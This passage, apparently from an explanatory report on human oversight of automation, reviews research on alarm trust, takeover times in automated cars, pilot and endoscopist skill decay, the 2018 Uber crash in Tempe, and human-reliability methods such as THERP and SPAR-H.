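The cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting courses. About 45 per cent were false, but they found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts ignored true ones or reacted to them later. Controllers were already following the traffic, so they could judge an alert quickly, and often they had dealt with the conflict before it sounded. A person who relies on the alarm to tell them when to look has much less information to judge it by. These alerts were also right about half the time, which made them far more useful than an alarm that is right 1 per cent of the time.

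In the table, only about 1 in 990,000 silent hours contains a fault. An operator who stops checking the gauges when the alarm is silent will therefore almost never be wrong, and will have more time for other work. This behaviour looks like complacency only when the alarm misses a fault. Alberdi (2009) objects to calling omission errors of this kind "over-reliance", partly on the basis of a case study in health care. The word suggests that people trust the machine too much, which leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures, when several other mechanisms may be involved. The table supports at least part of this objection. Even an operator with perfectly accurate beliefs about the alarm would have little reason to check, unless a missed fault would be serious enough to justify checking through hundreds of thousands of uneventful hours.

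### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to study how the amount of automation affects people when the automation works and when it fails. They ranked automation partly by which stage of a task it takes over. For the tank, a basic system would display the water level. A more advanced one would work out that there is a leak, the next would recommend closing a valve, and the most advanced would close the valve itself.

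In a meta-analysis, people and machines together performed better in normal operation when there was more automation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the tank example, this is the difference between the messages "there is a leak" and "close valve three". The meta-analysis summarised results largely by whether they were statistically significant, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

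Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the effect exists in real workplaces. Most of the experiments had used simplified tasks, often with students. When Jamieson and Skraaning examined data from licensed operators in full-scale simulators of nuclear power plant control rooms, they did not find the predicted trade-off. Plant operators have learned the process over years, work in crews and have many sources of information, any of which might protect them when one piece of automation fails.

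Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulator studies were not a proper test because they used an unsuitable kind of automation, didn't measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness badly. The studies might also have had too few participants to detect the effect, and the operators' own ratings gave it some support. These are serious weaknesses in a study whose main result is that it found no effect. But they don't strengthen the meta-analysis, which still can't show how large the effect is among experienced crews.

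Expertise alone is unlikely to remove the problem, since professional pilots in Mosier's simulator missed events that the automation didn't report and obeyed a false fire message. A whole control room, with several people and independent instruments, could more plausibly make up for what one distracted expert misses. Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, but they lacked a real crew's experience, procedures and division of work.

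### Tempe: a test driver who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee behind the wheel was there to watch the road and the automation, and to take over if the automation made a mistake.

The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the last seconds. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her movement into the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did nothing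 for a second, then sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator took the wheel just before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor supervision of operators and no adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and some months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

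The laboratory experiments only partly explain what the operator did. Parasuraman's participants neglected the automation because the experimenters had given them other work. The operator chose her distraction and broke a company rule, which Reason would call a violation. But without automation, a driver who spent a third of a trip looking at a phone would soon drift out of the lane. The automation kept the car in its lane, so she could look away repeatedly without consequence until the system failed.

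Uber's system was not very reliable either. The New York Times reported after the crash that the company's cars in Arizona had struggled to average 13 miles between interventions. Operators could still have become complacent, because in Parasuraman's experiment people also missed the failures of a routine that failed nearly half the time, as long as its failure rate was steady. Many of the interventions may also have been for clumsy driving, from which operators would have learned little about watching for pedestrians.

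Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the software did not warn the operator during that second. Warning the operator earlier would have caused more false alarms, but a later warning could not help.

The operator failed to prevent the crash but did not introduce the error behind it, since the car would have hit Herzberg with nobody in it. But her presence had influenced how Uber built the system. Uber relied on her for emergency braking, and its system switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever the computer was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, the car did not hit Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions, and in the other three it had slowed to less than 10 miles per hour when it hit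 her.

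## Can a person take over in time, and with enough skill?

The Uber operator in Tempe took the wheel before the impact, but too late to change anything. Someone who notices a failure still has to take over in time and control the system well enough to prevent an accident. The recovery share *r* in the formula *f* × (1 − *r*) + *e* can therefore be low even if people notice every failure. Researchers have measured how quickly people take over mostly in drivers, who often have only seconds, and how skillfully they do it mostly in airline pilots.

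### What happens during a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects a broken-down lorry ahead and sounds a warning. The driver has to hear the warning, recognise what it means, and then regain situation awareness by finding out how fast the car is going, what is in front of it and whether the next lane is free. They choose between braking and changing lanes, put down the phone, and move their hands and feet to the controls. After they start to steer or brake, they still have to stabilise the car.

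These steps overlap, so a driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver understands the traffic, and the driver may steer into a car in the next lane. Stabilising can also take much longer than reaching the controls. In a 2014 driving-simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to stabilise their steering.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, note that many researchers count a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. "Takeover time" in this research therefore means the time to the driver's first input, which may come well before the driver has stable control.

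### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave them 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 100 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers' times vary more than these averages do.

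To find out what lengthens a takeover, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition with the longer takeover time | Average difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the danger | 1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s | Six or more |
| Taking over for the first time instead of the second | 1.00 s | Six or more |
| No takeover warning | 0.58 s | Six or more |
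| Looking at another task without holding anything | 0.29 s | Six or more |
| A visual warning alone, compared with sound or vibration | 1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers who have longer to take over use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so the difference for available time does not mean that extra time makes them worse. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the same meta-analysis for the finding that longer time budgets generally go with better takeovers. Very fast responses can be a bad sign, since some of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them faster.

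Practice shortens takeover times, which suggests that the laboratory averages are too low for real emergencies. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many had practised before their later measurements. A driver on the road may face a first urgent takeover after months of uneventful trips, and the car may give no warning. A review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, lists such silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time.

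Averages are also a poor guide to crashes, because the slowest drivers are most likely to crash. Studies usually leave people who never respond out of the average. Earlier reviews suggested that 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a figure, because average times cannot show how often a driver will be dangerously late. Only five of the studies they reviewed used real cars, and people in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt.

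### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. The cars had Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver constantly supervises it. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. The researchers excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane.

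In 65.6 per cent of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, though usually only a fraction of a second before. But the danger often grew after they took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by the time to collision, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

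The time to collision can fall even during a good response, so this result does not mean that 78.5 per cent of the drivers took over badly. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. If its driver immediately brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and the other car keeps a steady speed, the gap stops shrinking with 10 metres left, but the time to collision still dips to 2.8 seconds. If the driver waits one second and then brakes equally hard, the gap stops shrinking just as the bumpers touch.

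Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within 5, but some were much more serious than these times suggest. They separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. After the driver took over, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40 per cent of these 323 cases.

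The recordings probably overstate how well people perform as fallbacks. Each contains a takeover, so drivers who failed to intervene are missing. Many also came from volunteers who had equipped their cars with openpilot, a driver-assistance and recording system, and who may pay more attention to their automation than most drivers do.

### A ten-second limit for the driver

Regulators can require a car to stop itself, which limits the harm if the driver is slow to take over. They have done this for automated lane keeping, which steers the car and controls its speed on motorway-type roads. While it is on, the system has primary control and performs the driving task, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for approving such cars. It took effect in January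 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that becomes more insistent within 4 seconds. The car keeps driving but suspends films or other entertainment on its built-in displays. If the driver has not taken over after at least 10 seconds, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it can begin this manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

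The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment raised the maximum to 130 and added provisions on lane changes. At 130, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs about 160 more to stop at the normal braking limit. The system therefore has to keep the car safe for more than half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over.

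Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but well below the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers needed to stabilise their steering. The automatic stop protects people in the car if the driver is asleep or ill. It gives less protection against a driver who grabs the wheel after 9 seconds, switches the system off and then steers badly. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard, though usually a smaller one than a moving car with nobody in control.

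### Startle and surprise

Airline pilots at cruising altitude usually have more time to take over than drivers do, but startle and surprise can use up some of it when a system fails suddenly. Startle is a reflex response to something abrupt and intense, such as a loud bang. The muscles tense and attention jumps to the source, but the reflex is over quickly. Surprise happens when events, loud or not, do not match what a person expected. It can last until the person finds a new explanation, which the pilots of Air France 447 never did. A pilot who is both startled and surprised may have to make sense of the failure while still stressed by the shock.

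In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues at NASA tested how surprise affects airline pilots' responses to emergencies. In a simulator, 18 pilots faced three emergencies that airlines regularly rehearse, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot met these emergencies both as presented in training and at less predictable moments. The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General later cited the experiment in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

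Annemarie Landman and colleagues found something similar in 2017 with 20 airline pilots who had just practised recovering from a stall. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them than when they expected it, so even very recent practice did not fully protect them from the effects of surprise.

Casner's explanation is that pilots in routine training practice responding to an emergency but not recognizing one, because they know which emergency comes next. Both studies were small. They may also understate the problem, since pilots expect something to go wrong in a simulator but mostly do not on an ordinary flight. This makes things difficult for engineers who have to assume a response time when they certify an aircraft.

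### How fast the failure develops

Bainbridge divides failures by speed, leaving the fastest to automatic responses and the slowest to people, and this division shows where these response times matter most. Very fast failures give no early signs, so monitoring the process closely would not help an operator respond to them.

Between these extremes, Bainbridge proposed that operators use drilled responses to "buy time". Pilots memorise the first steps for some emergencies for this reason, and look up the rest once the aircraft is under control. She said this approach requires operators to practise often in a realistic simulator, and designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If a failure requires more actions than a person can perform in the time available, the automation should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

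The experiments on surprise add a third condition, that the operator recognises which response the situation calls for. Even extensive practice in stall recovery helps a pilot little if they don't realise the aircraft has stalled.

By Bainbridge's standard, the automation should handle many of the urgent situations in which drivers have to take over. When a collision is 2 seconds away, a driver has less time than the average takeover took in the meta-analysis, even without counting the time the car needs to slow down. An attentive driver with a foot near the brake may take over in time, but a car that relies on this leaves no margin for a driver who is looking elsewhere. Automated lane keeping under the UN regulation comes closer to her standard, because the car handles imminent collisions and the driver handles problems that allow more time.

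### Which flying skills pilots keep

A person who has enough time to take over may still lack the skill. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated. Without a map display, some lost track of where they were or what the next navigational step should be, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had stopped working. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

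This pattern agrees with wider research on unused skills. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that skills requiring thinking or accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Bainbridge's explanation is that how easily people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it, and that they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Much the same may be true of navigating without a map.

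Casner's study did not follow the pilots over time, so it cannot show how good they had once been. Their handling skills may have survived because they learned to fly before automation did most of the flying. Bainbridge feared in 1983 that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have them. Casner's study cannot settle whether this has happened in aviation, because it tested only sixteen pilots, all of them experienced.

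Other studies also found weaknesses in handling. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) randomly selected 126 airline pilots and had them fly an approach by hand, using only the basic indications of whether they were on course. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, and the autopilot flies most of each one. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school.

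This does not necessarily contradict Casner, because a pilot can fly well enough to pass and still be less precise than a colleague who lands several times a week. However, the researchers did not decide who flew long-haul, so jet lag or another difference between the groups, rather than lack of practice, might explain part of the gap.

The most pessimistic results came from a 2010 study published by the Flight Safety Foundation. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 30 experienced US airline pilots flew several manoeuvres using only basic instruments and were scored out of 5, with 4 meeting the FAA standard. Their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits. Yet 80 per cent of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Pilots may be poor judges of their own manual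 skill, or these pilots may have been well practised at flying by hand with modern displays, which is easier than flying with basic instruments.

### What airlines and regulators know about manual skill

The PARC/CAST working group found weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills for manual flight (Finding 2), including in recovering from stalls and unusual attitudes, managing the aircraft's speed and height together, and handling the aircraft properly after control passes to them from the automation. In some accidents, the pilots did not notice that the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected, so they did not take control.

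The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had much less evidence that these manual flying skills were getting worse. Almost every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on manual skill. The frequency of handling errors in accidents does not settle the question either, because pilots also made such errors before modern automation. Trainers said the regular tests measured little, because the manoeuvres pilots had to fly by hand were well known and repetitive. Some also said pilots who learned the automation by "watching things happen" kept reacting to events when flying by hand, instead of planning ahead.

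The group's observations of ordinary flights suggest how difficult a rarely flown manoeuvre can be. Crews abandoned the landing on 3 per cent of unstable approaches, and 98 per cent of those crews exceeded some limit in the process, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Lack of practice is only one possible cause, because these approaches were already going badly.

The FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, according to an Inspector General audit that ran from March 2014 to November 2015 and included visits to nine randomly selected US airlines. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to check the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it mainly in "low-threat"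 environments, although its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Training gave little explicit attention to monitoring, the job pilots were doing instead. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned it. That may exaggerate the neglect, because 8 of the 9 airlines covered monitoring in their lessons on crew cooperation. But the auditors did not think those lessons were enough, and FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the callouts pilots are supposed to make.

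The auditors also heard from a pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf. He said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot can therefore pass without showing much manual skill.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study in medicine more directly compares people's unaided performance before and after they began using automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had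 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations performed without the software (22.4 per cent). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, however, so it cannot separate a loss of skill from other causes. Gan and Gan point out that the doctors' effort, the mix of patients or other conditions might have changed at the same time. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study covered 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

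The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations in which they used the AI software, which is also below their unaided rate before it was introduced. That could be because later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become worse at searching and the software made up for only part of the loss.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have changed a habit, such as how carefully they searched when no software was marking the screen. A missed adenoma is equally serious for the patient either way, but a habit might be easier to restore than a skill. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test them all on the same recordings.

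### Can practice stop the decline?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise in a simulator if that was impossible. A crude simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to duty. These rules keep people familiar with the job, but neither guarantees much practice without automation. A pilot can make the three landings and use the autopilot for nearly all the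 flying in between, and a reactor operator can work seven shifts without handling an emergency.

In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had not checked whether airlines had done so. A separate training rule, which airlines had until 2019 to follow, required simulator practice in hand-flown departures and arrivals, stall recovery, and loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident. The auditors thought this was an improvement, but the FAA had not explained how it knew the new amount of practice would be enough.

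Experiments provide clearer evidence that practice helps than of how much is needed. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave people ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session with an automated monitoring routine. Afterwards, those people detected more of the routine's failures than people who had left it on throughout. The experiment measured monitoring within one laboratory session, so the result may not apply to skills that fade over years. Gan and Gan report that in medical education, simulators combined with deliberate practice have taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Simulators could therefore plausibly replace some of the practice that automation takes away. But Gan and Gan found no study that establishes whether the amount people practise affects their later unaided performance, or how long lost ability takes to rebuild.

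They also explain why an organisation might let skill decline even when it foresees the decline. In their mathematical model, an organisation pays for practice and for errors that nobody catches. Better automation makes human skill less valuable while the automation works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one illustration, staff with a good automated checker catch 99.3 per cent of errors, compared with 86.8 per cent for staff with a weaker checker. The organisation with the good checker stops routine practice. When the checkers first fail, staff used to the good one catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for staff used to the weaker one. These numbers come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they show that skill can decline without anyone being careless.

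Retraining people after the automation fails does not help with the errors they face before the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, staff lose 10 per cent of their ability in each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. Their existing ability therefore falls three times before the training helps. To still have the minimum they need at that point, they must have about 1.37 times that minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³) on the day of the failure.

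## How do safety engineers count on a person in their calculations?

Engineers often have to estimate how reliably a person will recover from a failure before the system has ever run. The estimate goes into a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to operate. For a nuclear plant, this argument includes a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors along each path to an accident. A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. If the task is to recover from a failure, this probability is 1 − *r* in the formula *f* × (1 − *r*) + *e*. A low probability can justify leaving out expensive automatic protection, so how engineers estimate it matters a lot.

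### Adding up small errors

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up a base error rate for each one, and adjusts the rates for conditions such as stress. Swain and Guttmann had few records of reactor operators' errors, so they relied heavily on expert judgement and on data from other kinds of work.

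A companion guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the method to a small leak of reactor cooling water. Operators following the written procedure have a 0.01 chance of skipping any given step. Their chance of choosing the wrong switch is 0.003 among similar switches and 0.001 if the switches are clearly grouped by function. Most of these rates have an "error factor" of 3, meaning the true value could plausibly be three times higher or lower. Because the leak is an emergency, the analyst multiplies the rates by two for simple steps and by five for tasks that involve decisions or keeping track of several things.

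Outside the control room, an operator in protective clothing has to set valves on three levels of the plant. The chance that the supervisor forgets to send him has a base rate of 0.01, doubled to 0.02 for stress. The operator works from spoken instructions, and his chance of forgetting each of the three tasks has the same base rate, doubled for stress and again for the hot, uncomfortable clothing, which gives 0.04. The chance that nobody forgets anything is 0.98 × 0.96³, or about 87 per cent, which leaves a 13 per cent chance of an omission before any allowance for somebody noticing it. The NRC guide says that some analysts might find the repeated doubling too pessimistic.

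### A worked example

The NRC also uses a quicker method, SPAR-H, which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory published in its current form in 2005. It has two base error rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies each by eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation runs its work. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) explains that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, even a simple decision to act, so analysts should normally include both diagnosis and action.

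Suppose the operator of the imaginary water tank has to work out that it is leaking and then close a valve. There is barely enough time for the diagnosis, stress is high, and the symptoms are moderately complex. The published SPAR-H tables give these multipliers:

| Factor | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 (barely adequate) | 1 (normal) |
| Stress | 2 (high) | 2 (high) |
| Complexity | 2 (moderate) | 1 (normal) |
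| The other five factors | 1 | 1 |
| All factors multiplied | 40 | 2 |

For the action, the result is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. For the diagnosis, simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. But multiplying several bad factors together can produce a "probability" greater than 1, so SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more of them. If *N* is the base rate and *C* is the product of the factors, the corrected probability is

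*N* × *C* ÷ (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1)

which here is 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.29. Adding the action leaves the total at about 0.29, so the operator would fail nearly 3 times in 10. With a normal amount of time for the diagnosis, only two factors are unfavourable and no correction applies. The total is then 0.04 + 0.002, or about 4 per cent.

The result also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same influence twice, for example by rating stress as high only because time is short. An analyst who followed that advice here and set stress to normal would get 0.20 instead of 0.29.

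### How the predictions compared with real crews

In the late 2000s, an international group of regulators and research institutes tested such methods at the Halden research centre in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simulated reactor accidents. About a dozen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted which actions would be difficult and how often crews would fail.

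Most methods' predictions roughly separated the harder actions from the easier ones, but estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and many were too optimistic about the hardest actions. One of these came in a situation resembling the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stayed partly open after the crew had tried to close it, and the crew had five minutes to order a backup valve shut. The seven crews whose control panel wrongly showed the relief valve as closed all failed, while the seven whose panel showed it as open all succeeded.

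SPAR-H can represent a case like this. When instruments are missing or misleading, it multiplies the error rate for diagnosis by 50, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5. But the analyst has to foresee that the panel will mislead the crew, and an engineer who foresaw that might well have fixed the panel.

In a later study at an American plant's simulator, several teams applied the same method to the same events, and their estimates still differed considerably, possibly in part because they pictured the task differently. Boring (2018) points out that THERP includes extensive guidance on breaking down a task, whereas SPAR-H only helps the analyst estimate the probability of a failure that somebody else has already defined. The NRC has since developed a method called IDHEAS-ECA, which starts from the ways a person's thinking can fail and then considers what makes each more likely.

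These studies could not check the low probabilities that appear in most safety cases. If 14 crews all succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. The comparisons are therefore most informative about difficult tasks.

### One in ten for answering an alarm

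Chemical engineers often skip this detailed work and use a standard figure. In layer of protection analysis, they start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. They commonly count an operator who answers an alarm as a safeguard that fails 1 time in 10. That figure has to cover the whole chain, including the sensor, alarm, operator and valve.

Suppose the tank's level controller fails once every ten years in a way that would overflow the tank. If engineers assume the operator fails to prevent 1 in 10 of these overflows, they calculate one overflow per century. Adding an automatic shut-off that fails 1 time in 100 reduces the rate to one in 10,000 years.

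Engineers can take credit for an operator's response to an alarm only if the alarm is easy to tell apart from others and calls for a specific response, which the plant has written down and the operator has practised. The operator needs enough time to respond, often at least 10 minutes and in many companies more. The plant has to test the equipment regularly. The alarm and the response must also be independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other safeguards in the calculation. Under IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, engineers cannot claim that an alarm running through the ordinary control system reduces risk by more than about a factor of ten, however good the operator is.

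For a simple task with plenty of time, a failure probability of 0.1 is cautious compared with SPAR-H's base rates, which add up to 0.011. It is too low for the hurried operator in the worked example, and probably also for an operator in a control room where most alarms are false.

The independence condition is easy to break without noticing. In December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England stuck while the tank was filling. The operators' high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they never sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour that exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Operators can't respond to an alarm that the original fault has silenced, so their response should have been given zero credit in this case.

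### How many drivers could cope?

Car makers count on the driver when they classify possible malfunctions under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers imagine a malfunction, such as power steering that suddenly pulls to one side, and rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how likely the driver, or others such as pedestrians, are to avoid the harm. The last rating is called controllability.

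The three ratings together set an integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously the company must design and test the system. For a malfunction that could kill people in an everyday driving situation, the levels are:

| Class | Who could avoid the harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | People in general | None |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers | B |
| C2 | 90 to 99% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

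Engineers thus have less work to do on the machine when the driver is more capable. This is reasonable if the controllability class is right, but high controllability is hard to demonstrate. The standard mentions tests with 20 drivers. If all 20 cope, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that at least about 85 per cent of drivers would, which falls short even of C2. Demonstrating 99 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 drivers with no failures. Engineers also rely on expert judgement and experience with similar cars.

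The classes also assume a driver who is fit to drive and paying reasonable attention. That assumption suits a fault in ordinary steering but not a system that encourages the driver to look away, since distracted drivers can take several seconds to begin responding. To be safe, engineers have to treat many failures of such a system as C3.

### When the error and the recovery fail together

Multiplying two failure rates gives the chance of both failures only if the failures are independent. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person who fails at a task 5 per cent of the time and fails to recover 5 per cent of the time, which reduces the overall failure rate to 0.25 per cent. They are right that a chance to recover makes people more reliable than their first attempts suggest, but the 0.25 per cent figure assumes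 that the cause of the error does not also make recovery harder. Someone who misreads a label because the room is dark will probably misread it again when they check.

THERP has formulas for this. Let *k* be the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing connects it to the one before. If the earlier task has failed, the chance of the second failure is:

- *k* with zero dependence
- (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 with low dependence
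- (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 with moderate dependence
- (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 with high dependence
- 1 with complete dependence

Suppose an operator makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, and a colleague checking the work would miss 1 per cent of mistakes if their errors were independent.

| Dependence | Checker misses the operator's mistake | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% |
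| High | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% |

With high dependence, the pair fails about 50 times as often as you would expect from multiplying their error rates. The checker only halves the error rate, and making the checker more careful hardly helps, because under the formula they would miss half of the mistakes even if *k* were zero. Making the check less dependent, for example by giving the checker a different instrument to read, would help much more.

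In its reactor leak example, the NRC assumes high dependence between two operators in the same control room, and low to moderate dependence between them and their supervisor. In the earlier 5 per cent example, high dependence would raise the overall failure rate to 2.6 per cent, more than ten times the 0.25 per cent with no dependence.

The formulas are widely used, but their numbers are not well founded. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five place the probability of failure somewhere on the range from its value under independence to certainty. Low dependence moves it 5 per cent of the way to certainty, moderate about 14 per cent and high 50 per cent. Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts still use them unchanged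 more than 40 years later.

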